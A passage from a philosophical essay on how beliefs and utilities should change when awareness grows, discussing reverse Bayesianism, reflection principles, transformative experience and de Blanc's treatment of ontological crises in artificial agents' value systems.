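*Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025) reports an exception when a complete change of regime is possible. In that case, people eventually overhaul their model of the old world and adopt a very different view of the uncertainty they face. So they seem to keep the old probability ratios only if the new world is certain to contain parts of the old one.

### The picnic and the hay fever

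These experiments measured beliefs about money prizes, which participants presumably valued the same throughout. A discovery about the outcomes themselves raises a different problem. Suppose someone values a picnic at 10 and the cinema at 6, then notices that they might get hay fever. They split "picnic" into a picnic without symptoms, worth 10, and a picnic with hay fever, worth 0. They think the two are equally likely, so the picnic's expected utility is now 5 and they prefer the cinema.

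The change may be an expansion. Perhaps the agent was imagining a picnic without symptoms when they valued the picnic at 10, and "picnic with hay fever" is a new consequence. In Karni and Vierø's model, the agent used to consider one state, in which the picnic goes well, and now considers a second, in which it doesn't, and gives it a probability of 0.5. Both axioms hold. The picnic without symptoms is still worth 10 and the cinema 6, and the agent still prefers the picnic if they suppose there will be no hay fever. Their overall preference has reversed, although the utilities of the old consequences haven't changed.

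But perhaps "picnic" covered every sort of picnic they might have, including ones with hay fever, in which case the change is a refinement. If the old 10 was an average over both kinds, it can be preserved with hay fever picnics worth 0 only if picnics without symptoms are worth 20. If picnics without symptoms are worth 10, ones with hay fever must be worth 10 too. The values 10 and 0 average 5, so they can't preserve the old utility. Bradley holds that discovering a finer distinction gives no reason to change one's attitude to the undivided prospect, which would keep the picnic at 10. That seems wrong here, because the possibility of hay fever is a good reason to value a picnic less.

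Dietrich has a more permissive rule for utilities. When awareness changes, the person may only rescale the utilities of outcomes that appear in both world-models. The cinema is the only such outcome here, and any number can be rescaled into any other, so the rule allows whatever values the person gives to the two kinds of picnic. Dietrich also describes a stricter, "classical" agent, for whom a coarse outcome is always worth the average of its parts. He doubts that anyone with limited awareness could meet this standard, because they would have to average over distinctions they haven't drawn.

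Whether the new preference is derived depends on what the person already cared about. Suppose they have had hay fever every June for years and hate it, but forgot about it while planning. Dietrich would call this non-radical unawareness, since they could have thought of the possibility but didn't. They already had a settled dislike of picnics with hay fever, in the dispositional sense that Mahtani describes. The reversal follows from that dislike and a new belief about Saturday, so it is derived. They already had a utility for the split outcome, and they have preserved it.

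Now suppose they have never had hay fever but have always disliked feeling ill. This dislike explains why they value a picnic with hay fever less than one without, but not why they value it at 0. If they had valued it at 4, the picnic would have averaged 7 and they would still have preferred it to the cinema, as they would have at any value above 2. Unless their old preferences already implied a value below 2, those preferences and the new belief don't fully explain the reversal, so it is only partly derived.

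In the most extreme case, the new outcome is unlike anything the person has experienced or imagined, and none of their existing preferences apply to it. When they give it a value, they acquire a new fundamental preference rather than deriving one from an earlier preference or changing an old one. Rules for preserving old utilities don't apply to this outcome because it had no old utility.

Suppose instead that thinking about hay fever put them off picnics altogether, so that even a picnic without symptoms was worth only 4 to them. If they had been imagining a picnic without symptoms all along, and no other preference explained the change, they would have reversed their ranking of two old consequences, which is a fundamental preference change. The invariant risk preferences condition rules this out, but only by assuming that tastes for old consequences stay the same.

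## Whether exploitation and reflection arguments extend to awareness growth

Exploitation and reflection arguments apply very differently depending on whether an agent suspects that her model leaves something out. For example, hay fever may take someone planning a picnic completely by surprise, or she may suspect that she has overlooked something without being able to say what it is.

A trader can't easily exploit someone who is completely surprised. Someone who expects no change has no reason to buy the protection that the trader sold Ines, and if the trader relies on knowing more than his customer, his profit doesn't show that she is irrational. The arguments for updating on evidence are therefore the most promising source of a rule for surprises.

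### Arguments for conditioning, applied to new possibilities

Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, tries to extend six arguments for conditioning to awareness growth. The arguments use three methods, each with one version about practical gains and another about accuracy, which is how close a person's probabilities are to the truth. Both versions of a method give the same result.

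| Method | Constraint after refinement | Constraint after expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the expected value of updating plans | None | None |
| Look for updating plans that bring a sure loss | Only on the plan | Only on the plan |
| Use the old probabilities to evaluate possible new ones | Keep the old probabilities | None |

Peter Brown's 1976 argument compares the expected utility of updating plans. Suppose a person must make a choice after hearing some news. Her plan specifies which probabilities to adopt for each thing she might hear, and those probabilities determine what she will choose. The plan therefore leads to a particular utility in each possible world, and its expected utility is the average of these, weighted by her present probabilities. Brown proved that no plan has higher expected utility than conditioning, and that any other plan has lower expected utility in at least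 one possible decision. As with the Dutch strategy, a conclusion about her actual beliefs requires the further premise that people should carry out their plans.

This argument faces a problem because a person can list the news she might hear but not the ideas she might have. If she wonders how she would respond to the idea of a second tenant in Bob's flat, she has already had the idea. Pettigrew suggests two solutions. An updating plan could be a disposition, which people can have without knowing what would trigger it. Or it could be a way to assess people from outside, so that a change of mind is rational if some rational plan would have recommended it, even if nobody could have adopted that plan beforehand.

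Neither suggestion makes Brown's calculation work. In the original argument, each possible world settles which piece of news the person will hear. The worlds she can describe don't settle which new ideas she will have, so a plan has no definite utility in any of them and there is nothing to average. If an assessor filled in the missing probabilities for her in a way that fits the ones she has, the calculation would favor keeping all her old probabilities. But Pettigrew objects that this begs the question, because it evaluates the new probabilities only from points of view that agree with her old ones.

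David Lewis's Dutch strategy for conditioning extends better. Part of it shows that a bookmaker can exploit a person unless her present probabilities are a weighted average of those she might adopt under her plan. Pettigrew calls this requirement the Weak Reflection Principle. It makes sense even when the plan covers new ideas, but it is very permissive. Suppose someone thinks her friend Jan is equally likely to be on the political left or right. She is disposed to lower her probability that Jan is on the left to 5/12 if she comes to distinguish socialists from communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if she comes to distinguish social from fiscal conservatives. These dispositions are peculiar, but the two probabilities average to 1/2, so nobody can make a sure profit from them.

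If plans are only a tool for assessing people, the principle rules out nothing. Suppose an agent's credence jumps from 1/2 to 9/10 when she first thinks of communists. An assessor can always imagine a plan that would have taken her to 1/10 after some other discovery, so that the two credences average to her original 1/2.

Dmitri Gallow's 2019 argument for conditioning does not rely on plans. It assumes that when evidence rules out some possible worlds, a person stops caring how accurate she would be in them. Gallow showed that conditioning then maximizes expected accuracy, as judged by her old probabilities. In a pure refinement, no world is ruled out, so she maximizes expected accuracy by keeping her old probabilities. Suppose she thinks Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then learns that liberals include classical liberals and ordoliberals. According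 to this argument, the two kinds of liberal must have probabilities that add up to 1/3. Pettigrew thinks she could just as reasonably give each of the four groups 1/4, because that is what she would have done if she had known about them from the start.

Gallow's argument fails entirely when awareness grows by expansion. If an agent who had not considered leftists now thinks of them, her old probabilities don't cover all the possibilities, so she can't use them to calculate the expected accuracy of any new set of probabilities.

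All of these arguments are about probabilities. The practical versions use the same utility function to evaluate the options and to predict what the person will choose, so they can't show that a discovery should leave her utilities unchanged. One could apply Gallow's method to utilities by asking which new utility function would be best according to the old one. The answer would normally be the old one itself, since someone who wants to see the opera on Saturday also wants to keep choosing the opera until then. But this is the same preference that makes Ines pay the trader, and it doesn't show that acquiring a new taste is irrational.

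### When old probabilities lose their authority

Gallow's argument assumes that a person's old probabilities should still constrain what she believes after the discovery. Some philosophers would reject this because they think a body of evidence permits only one set of probabilities. On their view, the evidence alone determines what she should believe after the discovery, so her earlier beliefs are irrelevant.

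Pettigrew's own account is for people who think the same evidence can permit several sets of probabilities. On this account, a person's own set has authority for her only because she sees the world through it. A new idea can make her stand back from her opinions, as can illness, grief or political upheaval. For example, someone who hears for the first time that the world might have begun five minutes ago, complete with everyone's memories, may stop trusting most of what she believes.

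Usually the effect is more limited. Roughly, she has reason to reconsider a probability when she realises she would have arrived at a different one if she had known about the new possibility from the start. Thinking of leftists may undermine her opinions about Jan's politics, but it gives her no reason to reconsider how many white rhinos are left in the wild. Gallow's argument still applies to her probabilities about the rhinos, so she should not change them.

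In Jan's case, the agent may even have to change her probabilities. Suppose she gave probability 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. She would then pay £1 for each of three tickets, one per group, where each ticket pays £3 if Jan belongs to its group. If Jan belongs to one of the three groups, the agent breaks even, but if Jan is a leftist, the agent loses £3. Once she sees that Jan might be a leftist, she can see that the three bets together might lose money and can't make any. This is a reason to give some probability to Jan being a leftist, but it doesn't determine how much.

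Pettigrew thinks no norm governs when a person's probabilities should lose their authority. Someone who gave up all her opinions because of a trivial new idea would therefore violate no norm. That seems too lenient, but none of the six arguments supplies the missing norm.

Pettigrew even allows people to switch between permissible probabilities when they have neither learned nor thought of anything new. Suppose someone gives rain on Saturday a probability of 0.3 on Thursday and 0.7 on Friday. We can measure her inaccuracy each day by squaring the difference between her probability and the truth, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Her total is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58 whether or not it rains. If she had held 0.5 on both days, it would have been 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so she would have been more accurate overall either way. Pettigrew replies that by Friday she can no longer choose 0.5 for both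 days. She can only stay at 0.3, which will be better if it stays dry, or move to 0.7, which will be better if it rains. Ines is in a similar position, because by Wednesday she can't undo her loss.

### Predicting the effect of an unknown possibility

People who suspect they are missing something can sometimes predict how finding it would affect them. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, someone is deciding whether to go to the beach or stay at home with a television series. She gives sun and cloud a probability of 0.4 each and keeps 0.2 for some kind of weather she hasn't thought of. She can't plan for mist because it hasn't occurred to her, but she can ask whether discovering the missing kind of weather would make her more or less confident of sun, and this is enough to state a reflection principle.

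They call it Awareness Reflection. For any proposition $A$ that she can already consider,

$$P(A \mid \text{my more aware probabilities will be } P^+) = P^+(A)$$

As with van Fraassen's reflection principle, if an agent is sure that her awareness will grow, her present probability for sun must equal the average of the probabilities she might have afterwards. This requirement applies only if nothing else happens to her in the meantime and, in particular, only if she expects to be just as rational and well informed as she is now.

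Steele and Stefánsson support the principle with a Dutch book. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that she will end up 40% confident of sun once she has thought of the missing weather. Supposing that she will, she now thinks sun 60% likely, which violates the principle. A bookmaker can offer her these bets, each of which she will consider fair when he offers it:

- Bet 1: she pays €30 for a ticket worth €100 if she ends up at 40% and it is sunny.
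- Bet 2: she pays €30 for a ticket worth €60 if she doesn't end up at 40%.
- Bet 3: she pays €10 for a ticket worth €20 if she does.
- Bet 4, only once she is at 40%: for €40, she sells a ticket worth €100 if it is sunny.

| Net gain in euros | Ends at 40%, sunny | Ends at 40%, not sunny | Doesn't end at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +70 | −30 | −30 |
| Bet 2 | −30 | −30 | +30 |
| Bet 3 | +10 | +10 | −10 |
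| Bet 4 | −60 | +40 | no bet |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

No bet mentions mist, so the bookmaker doesn't need to know what the agent will discover. But the agent must already have opinions about what her later probabilities might be. Steele and Stefánsson accept that people often won't have such opinions, and offer a weaker version of the principle that allows the conditional probability to be undefined.

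The bets against the beachgoer have the same weakness as those against the woman who might take LSQ. If she ends up at 40%, she loses money only by making Bet 4, which her present probabilities don't support. By Briggs's test, the bookmaker may only be profiting from her doubts about her later self. The best reply is that the principle applies only if she expects to be as rational and well informed as before, which rules out such doubts. But that expectation is already a good reason to trust her later self, and the bets add little.

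Awareness can also grow without improving anyone's judgment. Someone selling flood insurance might tell a homeowner about six real ways the house could flood that the owner hadn't considered, but none of the ways it could stay dry. The owner is now more aware, but may well overestimate the danger. Steele and Stefánsson could say that more has happened than a growth in awareness. The condition that nothing else happens would then have to exclude any selection of new possibilities that is likely to mislead.

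Awareness Reflection is a weaker requirement than planning to follow reverse Bayesianism. Suppose the beachgoer thinks she is equally likely to end up with probabilities of 0.6 for sun and 0.2 for cloud, or the other way round. The average is 0.4 for each, as the principle requires. But she is certain that she will come to think one is three times as likely as the other, so she expects to violate reverse Bayesianism, which requires the old ratios to stay the same. Her expectations may also affect her choice. If she dislikes being uncertain about her later opinions, she might stay at home rather than risk changing her mind as she arrives at the beach.

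### Expecting to prefer something else

Steele and Stefánsson propose a similar principle for preferences, Preference Awareness Reflection. If a person predicts that she will become more aware and that nothing else will happen to her, she should not predict that her ranking of any two acts will change.

The principle is less strict than it sounds, because they interpret these predictions as averages. Suppose the beach is worth 6 to her and staying at home 5. She thinks there is an 80% chance that, after thinking of the missing weather, she will value the beach at only 4, and a 20% chance that she will value it at 14. She will probably come to prefer staying at home, but the average value of the beach is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 14 = 6, so she satisfies the principle. She also has a reason to keep both options open, since she could then stay at home in the first case and go to the beach in the second.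 Keeping them open is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 14 = 6.8, compared with 6 for committing to the beach now.

Suppose she is sure she will value the beach at 4. If she still prefers the beach today, she should be willing to pay something to remove the option of staying at home. Steele and Stefánsson have no Dutch book against her and rely on this willingness to pay. Their argument is therefore a version of the protection pump in which a new idea, rather than a change of taste, causes the reversal.

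They see that this argument could also count rational choices as irrational. For example, a father who vividly remembers his sleepless nights with toddlers can rationally have a vasectomy because he expects to want another child one day. They answer that he knows more now than he will then, or at least remembers those nights better, whereas the beachgoer would be paying to act on less information.

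This answer makes the case depend mainly on the quality of the later preference rather than on the payment. It works well when the weather she hasn't thought of matters because of its effect on a day at the beach. If she is sure that thinking of it will make the beach look worse, she has a reason to lower her estimate today. Steele and Stefánsson note that if she obeys Awareness Reflection and expects her preferences between certain outcomes to stay the same, she will automatically satisfy the preference principle.

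The preference principle therefore requires something extra only when she expects those preferences to change. Suppose she predicts that thinking about mist will make her stop liking beaches, even in sunshine, although it will teach her nothing about sunny beaches. If this change is more than a growth in awareness, the principle doesn't apply. Otherwise, it requires her to stop liking sunny beaches today. It is hard to see why she should, since her later self won't know anything more about them.

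Like other reflection principles, both of these constrain her only before the discovery. If she obeys them beforehand and then comes to prefer something she was certain she would never prefer, she has violated neither. If she never suspected that anything was missing, they don't constrain her at all.

### Putting a value on what one cannot describe

Someone who thinks a possibility may be missing has to take that into account when she chooses. The conservationist might prefer to release the moth given every possibility she can name, but still decide against it because she expects the ones she can't name to be bad. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, show how to measure this attitude. They add a consequence $x$, meaning "none of the above", to the list of known consequences and derive a utility for it from the agent's choices. This utility is high if she is excited about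 the unknown and low if she fears it.

One of their examples involves two medicines for the same condition. The old one is familiar, and the new one has done better in trials but might have side effects that nobody has imagined. Suppose that success is worth 10 and failure 0, and that a patient has these probabilities:

| | Success | Failure | Something unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old medicine | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
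| New medicine | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The old medicine is worth 6 to her and the new one is worth 7 + 0.1 × $u(x)$. If she values the unknown at −20, the new medicine is worth 5, so she takes the old one. She would still rather bet on the new medicine's success than on the old one's. Karni and Vierø point out that these two preferences together show she suspects there may be a result other than success or failure. If she thought those were the only possible results, she would take the medicine she would rather bet on.

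A bet on something unknown must be possible to settle. Nobody can promise to deliver an unknown consequence $x$ if no new consequence turns up, so the model allows acts to yield $x$ only in states where the agent discovers something.

Paying to delay a decision can be another sign of the same suspicion. Suppose the beachgoer could leave a friend instructions for every kind of weather she can describe. If she thinks her list is complete and trusts both her friend and her present tastes, she gains nothing by waiting to decide for herself. If she pays to wait, she probably suspects that her instructions leave something out. In the earlier example, she would pay up to 0.8 to keep both options open. Her willingness to pay is only indirect evidence, though, because she might also pay to wait if she expected her tastes to change for some other reason.

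Karni and Vierø allow a discovery to change how much a person thinks is still unknown. Mapping a new region leaves less of the Earth to discover, whereas discovering the structure of DNA opened up many new questions. But they again assume that a discovery doesn't change how people rank lotteries over the old consequences. One experimental study they cite could not reject this assumption, but another found that people's attitudes to risk changed after they experienced a situation with unforeseen possibilities, perhaps because they suspected there were more to come.

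This model does not require any relation between the utility of $x$ and the utility of the consequence that actually turns up. The patient who values the unknown at −20 may find that the new side effect is a metallic taste, which she values at −1. She can still think that her earlier fear was reasonable.

*An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø 2021) extends this approach to many periods, which makes planning much harder. With two possible actions and one known consequence, there are four possible states after one period. After three periods, there are 618 possible histories if each period can bring new consequences, compared with 64 in a standard model with four states in each period. One of Vierø's axioms simplifies the agent's view of unknown consequences to keep this complexity manageable.

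In Vierø's model, a discovery can change the agent's preferences, so no plan is certain to remain the best. Vierø therefore requires only forward-looking dynamic consistency. The agent's plan must fit her current forecast of her later preferences, but she may abandon it when her awareness grows, which the ordinary axiom of dynamic consistency would not allow. She will still think the plan was right given what she was aware of when she made it.

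### Transformative experiences

L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some of life's biggest decisions can't be made rationally. People who have never had a child can't know what it will be like for them, and they can't learn this from other parents' descriptions. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative. It can also be personally transformative, changing what the person fundamentally cares about. Paul thinks that if what the experience is like matters to the decision, a prospective parent lacks the values needed to calculate expected utility.

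Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, accept that a transformative experience can be radically new, but not that it makes rational choice impossible. They describe it as awareness growth that the person expects. This growth might be an expansion, as when a new parent discovers a kind of tiredness that still allows people to function reasonably well. Or it might be a refinement, as when she realises that her enjoyment of company depends on how sociable her child is. She can't describe these possibilities beforehand, but she can include a catch-all for them.

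To find a value for the catch-all, she imagines how a version of herself who was more aware but otherwise the same would value it. If $v$ is her present value function and $v^+$ is one she might have later, their principle for any outcome $o$ is

$$v(o \mid \text{my more aware values will be } v^+) = v^+(o)$$

Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that she would value the unknown part of parenthood at 40 and a 40% chance that she would value it at −20. She should now value it at 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × (−20) = 16. This calculation requires her to be sure that her awareness will grow and that nothing else about her will change. She must also expect her probabilities for the events to stay the same, and not care which values she ends up with. Steele and Stefánsson avoid the problem of scale that affected averages of Ines's later utilities by simply assuming that the value functions are comparable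 in both units and levels.

One might doubt that anybody could have sensible probabilities for her own reactions to something she can't describe, but Steele and Stefánsson reply that people can learn from similar decisions. They build on work by Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who suggest a version of Murphy's law for interventions in the environment: surprises happen, and they are always bad. The lesson may be different in other areas, since someone who has changed careers several times might have found some surprises moderately good and others moderately bad. Paul, like Karni and Vierø, would base the value of the catch-all more on the person's attitude to discovery or surprise. Steele and Stefánsson regard this as a last resort, because a prospective parent cares mostly about parenthood itself.

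Their treatment of personal transformation is less convincing. They advise a prospective parent to defer to later selves whom she considers more enlightened and to ignore the rest. To tell them apart, she needs a standard for judging values that doesn't come from those later selves. Many values that parents acquire come from loving a particular child, as in Harman's examples, and coming to love someone involves more than becoming aware of new possibilities. If the principle excludes that love, it covers only part of what a prospective parent has to decide.

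### When it pays to refine one's values

Some awareness growth comes from deliberately thinking harder about one's options. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that this is worth doing under certain conditions. The proof uses Jeffrey's framework, which lets an agent divide an option into more specific ones.

Suppose a week by the sea is worth 10 to Ines and a week in the city is worth 9. She expects that further thought would reveal two kinds of seaside holiday, one worth 14 and the other 6, but she can't yet say what distinguishes them. If she booked now, she would be equally likely to get either kind, so the average is still 10. Once she knows the difference, she can book the better kind, which raises the expected value of her choice from 10 to 14. London and Mohseni compare this to unpacking a bundle and choosing the best item in it instead of accepting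 the average. They prove that refining a currently best option always has positive expected value if the agent is uncertain how it will divide and reflection is free.

If each round of reflection involves some loss and brings a smaller gain than the last, the agent should stop when the next round's expected gain is less than its loss. If Ines expects gains of 4, 2 and 1 from successive rounds and a loss of 1.5 from each, she should stop after two rounds.

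London and Mohseni also show how refinement might resolve conflicts. It can reveal an option that is best according to two competing values, so the agent doesn't have to weigh them against each other. It can help two people as well, as when an arborist and a baker fighting over a rare orange realise that one wants the seeds and the other the rind.

The main result assumes that the agent can choose between the more specific options. Ines can choose what kind of holiday to book, but someone planning a picnic can't simply choose not to get hay fever. If a picnic is worth 14 without hay fever and 6 with it, and the two are equally likely, noticing the difference leaves the picnic's value at 10. Reflection could still be worthwhile, but only if it might lead to a different choice, such as going to the cinema or taking an antihistamine.

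Another assumption is what London and Mohseni call the Refinement Reflection Principle. It requires the present value of an option to equal the value that the agent expects it to have after reflection:

$$U_0(A) = E[U_1(A)]$$

They don't derive this principle from the axioms of Jeffrey's theory, and it has the same problem of scale as other averages of later utilities. They also set transformative experiences aside and apply their results to cases in which an agent specifies its existing commitments more precisely.

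Someone who loves steak might suspect that an hour's serious thought about cattle would put her off it for good. If she still values steak as much as before, she violates the principle, and the theorem doesn't apply to her. She might well trust the conclusions she would reach and start eating less steak now. But if she regards the likely change as mere squeamishness, she can expect the hour's thought to deprive her of many dinners she would have enjoyed.

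## Translating a utility function into a new ontology

When an agent replaces its model of the world, the new model may contain none of the old outcomes. The headache sufferer, for example, still has a utility function over amounts of toxin, but the new model contains no such amounts. Dynamic consistency does not apply because the two models share no acts.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is the best-known formal treatment of this problem. Suppose programmers teach an agent classical physics and give it the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined, so it can no longer tell how desirable a state is. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the agent has to resolve it before it can plan.

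The blog post *Ontological Crisis in Humans* describes a robot that collects spare change around the house. A prankster replaces the robot's model of everyday objects with particle physics. Its utility function still needs a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so it returns an error and the robot crashes. According to the post, people avoid this by keeping their everyday model for judging what is good and using physics only to improve certain predictions.

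Recent formal work often leaves this problem out. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, keeps the agent's world-model fixed, though it notes that real agents can revise theirs. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study an agent that abandons its causal model when it sees something the model can't explain. Their example is a colonial governor who pays a bounty for dead cobras and finds that people have started breeding them. But every model the agent might adopt includes utility as a variable, so the agent never has to translate it.

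### De Blanc's method

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, enters a new hidden state and receives a sensor reading. The action and the previous state determine the probabilities of the new state, and the new state determines the probabilities of the readings. The old model $O_0$ and the new model $O_1$ can have different hidden states, but they have the same possible actions and readings, which depend on the agent's body.

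A translation map $\phi$ assigns to each new state a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state $s$ is then an average of old utilities:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_i \phi(i \mid s)\, U_0(i)$$

De Blanc wants the map to meet three conditions:

- It should depend only on the structure of the two models, and not on how anyone has labelled their states.
- If the models have exactly the same structure, it should match each state with its counterpart.
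- If they have nearly the same structure, it should come close to doing so.

He looks for such a map, $\phi$, together with a second one in the opposite direction, which he writes as $\phi^{-1}$ although it may not be a true inverse. The pair should make each model simulate the other as closely as possible. This idea comes from bisimulation in computer science, where two systems count as equivalent if each can match the other step by step. For example, the agent could predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the state into the old model, working out the result there and translating back.

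Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far such a prediction is from the truth. If the true probabilities are $p$ and the predicted ones are $q$, it is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is zero if the two match, and it grows as the prediction gives less probability to what really happens. With base-2 logarithms, if an event is sure to happen, a prediction that gives it a probability of 1/2 has a divergence of 1 bit, and one that gives it 1/4 has 2 bits.

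Let $T^x$ be a model's table of transition probabilities for action $x$, and $A$ its table of probabilities for sensor readings. De Blanc chooses the two maps to minimise

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

The first two terms measure how badly the old model simulates the new one, and the last two measure the reverse. (The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's description in words, because the matrices in his printed formula don't have compatible sizes.)

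### A corridor with a fifth place

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

His program started from random maps and kept making small improvements until none was left. Searches like this can get stuck, and the program reached several different stopping points. This was the best map it found in ten runs:

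| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old right end had a utility of 1 and the other places had 0, so the new right end gets 1 and the other four places get 0. As de Blanc says, this agrees with intuition, but it is an easy case because the right end has its own sensor reading in both models. Any map that preserves what the agent sees has to match the old right end with the new one.

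The middle places all look the same to the agent. Suppose the agent's goal was to stand in the old third place. The translated utilities, in the "Old 3" row, are 0.496 for the new third place, 1 for the new fourth and 0 for the rest. The agent should therefore head for the fourth place and treat the third as about half as good.

In the old model, the third place was two steps right of the left end and one step left of the right end. In the longer corridor, the first description fits the third place and the second fits the fourth. The old utility function did not distinguish between these descriptions, because in the old model both had to fit the same place.

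The map also works poorly in the middle of the corridor. If the agent steps right from the new second place, it reaches the new third. To simulate this with the old model, it translates its position to the old second place, steps right to the old third and translates back. De Blanc's reverse map then gives the new fourth place a probability of 0.715 and the new third only 0.283, a divergence of about 1.8 bits. Even translating the new third place into the old model and back, without a step, recovers it with a probability of only 0.276, lower than the probabilities for the second place (0.360) and the fourth (0.355). De Blanc notes that a round trip nearly recovers the original information, which is true at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle.

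### Rival maps

An agent could match places by counting steps from one end. If it counts from the left, the new third place matches the old third. The new fourth place would match the old right end, but the agent can see that this place isn't an end, so it matches it with the old third too. If it counts from the right, the new fourth place matches the old third, and the new second and third both match the old second. All these maps fit the sensor readings perfectly. The table shows what they imply for an agent whose goal was the old third place.

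| Map | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from the left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Counting from the right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| De Blanc's | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the agent can stay in the third place or take a gamble with a 70% chance of reaching the fourth place and a 30% chance of reaching the first. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 on every map. An agent that counted from the left would stay, while the other two would gamble. Yet all three maximise expected utility before and after the revision, so they satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms at both times, as would an agent that assigned its new utilities at random.

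De Blanc prefers his map because it comes closest to matching the structure of the two models. This is another form of minimal change, and its merits are again practical. He writes from the point of view of programmers, who build an agent to achieve something and want it to keep doing so. If the agent counted from the left instead, its programmers might be disappointed, but the agent wouldn't have failed by any standard of its own. De Blanc also calls his method ad hoc and says it can't handle large models.

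Jeffrey's theory does not require the agent to use the translation formula, even though it has the same form as Jeffrey's averaging formula. The theory would require the averaging if 0.496 were the agent's probability of being in the old third place, given that it is in the new third. But the agent now believes that the corridor never had the four places it imagined, so 0.496 is not its probability of being in one of them. The number measures how well the two models fit together, and an agent can accept that measurement without using it to decide what to want.

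Readers on internet forums raised other objections. One asked why de Blanc used Kullback-Leibler divergence, which changes if the true and predicted probabilities are swapped. A different measure might have selected a different map. Another thought it was premature to look for an algorithm because the choice of ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems.

A third critic argued that the agent shouldn't need to construct a map, because the evidence for a new model usually suggests one. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for combining velocities on the new scale. Similarly, in the corridor, if the agent found the extra place while walking up to the right-hand wall, it would naturally match the first three places to the old ones, but if it found it just after leaving the left-hand wall, it would match the last three. De Blanc's first condition excludes this information,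 because the finished models are the same in both cases.

The same critic had a second objection, which applies even if the map is given. Suppose an agent wants to get as far as possible along a line with positions 0 to 9, where each position's utility equals its number. The agent then learns that the line has a hundred positions, 0 to 99, ten for each old one. The obvious map gives positions 30 to 39 a utility of 3 and position 40 a utility of 4, so the agent is now indifferent between 30 and 39 but prefers 40 to 39. A smooth function such as $(x - 4.5)/10$ seems more faithful to the goal, and its average over each group of ten equals the old utility.

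Another reader replied that de Blanc's maps are probabilistic, so they can blend neighbouring positions and avoid sudden jumps. That answers the objection to jumps but doesn't determine how much to blend. The critic proposed choosing among the functions with the right averages by preferring smooth, symmetrical and simple ones. The agent's original utility function doesn't supply these preferences about how to translate it.

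### Contracts that both models can settle

The threat of exploitation might select a map even if synchronic norms don't, but any contract that spans the revision has to use terms that both models share. In de Blanc's setting, these are the actions and the sensor readings. A trader can't sell the agent a ticket to "the third place" and settle it after the revision, because the two of them would first have to agree which place that was.

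Under one such contract, the trader takes the agent to the left-hand wall and then two steps right. Under another, he takes it to the right-hand wall and then one step left. In the old model both lead to the third place, so an agent with that goal values each at 1. In the new model the first contract leads to the third place, which de Blanc's map values at 0.496, and the second leads to the fourth, which it values at 1.

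Suppose the agent also values money, at a constant rate of €100 per unit of utility, and starts with the second contract. Before the revision, it accepts €1 to exchange this contract for the first. Afterwards it pays €50 to change back, since the difference is now worth €50.40 to it. It ends up with its original contract and €49 less. As with the simple swap that cost Ines €2, the trader profits only by knowing more than the agent or by being lucky.

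Avoiding such losses is also a bad way to choose a map. Counting from the left avoids this loss because it values both contracts at 1. But if the goal had been the old second place, which was one step right of the left-hand wall and two steps left of the right-hand wall, the trader could profit from an agent that counts from the left. Those directions now lead to the second and third places, which that agent values at 1 and 0. A map that fits the sensor readings can rule out both losses only by giving all three middle places the same utility, which would make the agent indifferent between them.

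An agent might instead foresee the revision. If it already suspects that the corridor has five places, the new model is one of the possibilities it is considering, so it can decide in advance how much it would value each place. Discovering the fifth is then ordinary learning. But it might expect only that some new model will reverse its preference between the two contracts. The trader could then offer it protection, as he did with Ines. The agent would have a reason to buy if it thought it would mistranslate its goal, but not if it thought the new model would show it where the contracts really lead.

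An agent that expects to revise its model shouldn't expect to reverse a preference between prospects that both the old and new models can describe, unless new information would explain the reversal or the agent is willing to pay to prevent it. Like the reflection principles, this constraint applies only to changes the agent can predict. Halpern and colleagues point out that their agent need not anticipate how she will react to evidence that none of her models can explain.

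The headache sufferer can make contracts about juice deliveries, headache-free days and euros, which appear in both models. If they wanted fewer toxins only in order to have fewer headaches, they will stop paying for juice once they think it doesn't help, which is a derived change. If they also wanted a body free of toxins for its own sake, no test defined in the new model could settle a bet on whether they had one, so no trader could exploit the way they translated that desire.

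### Concepts that carry over

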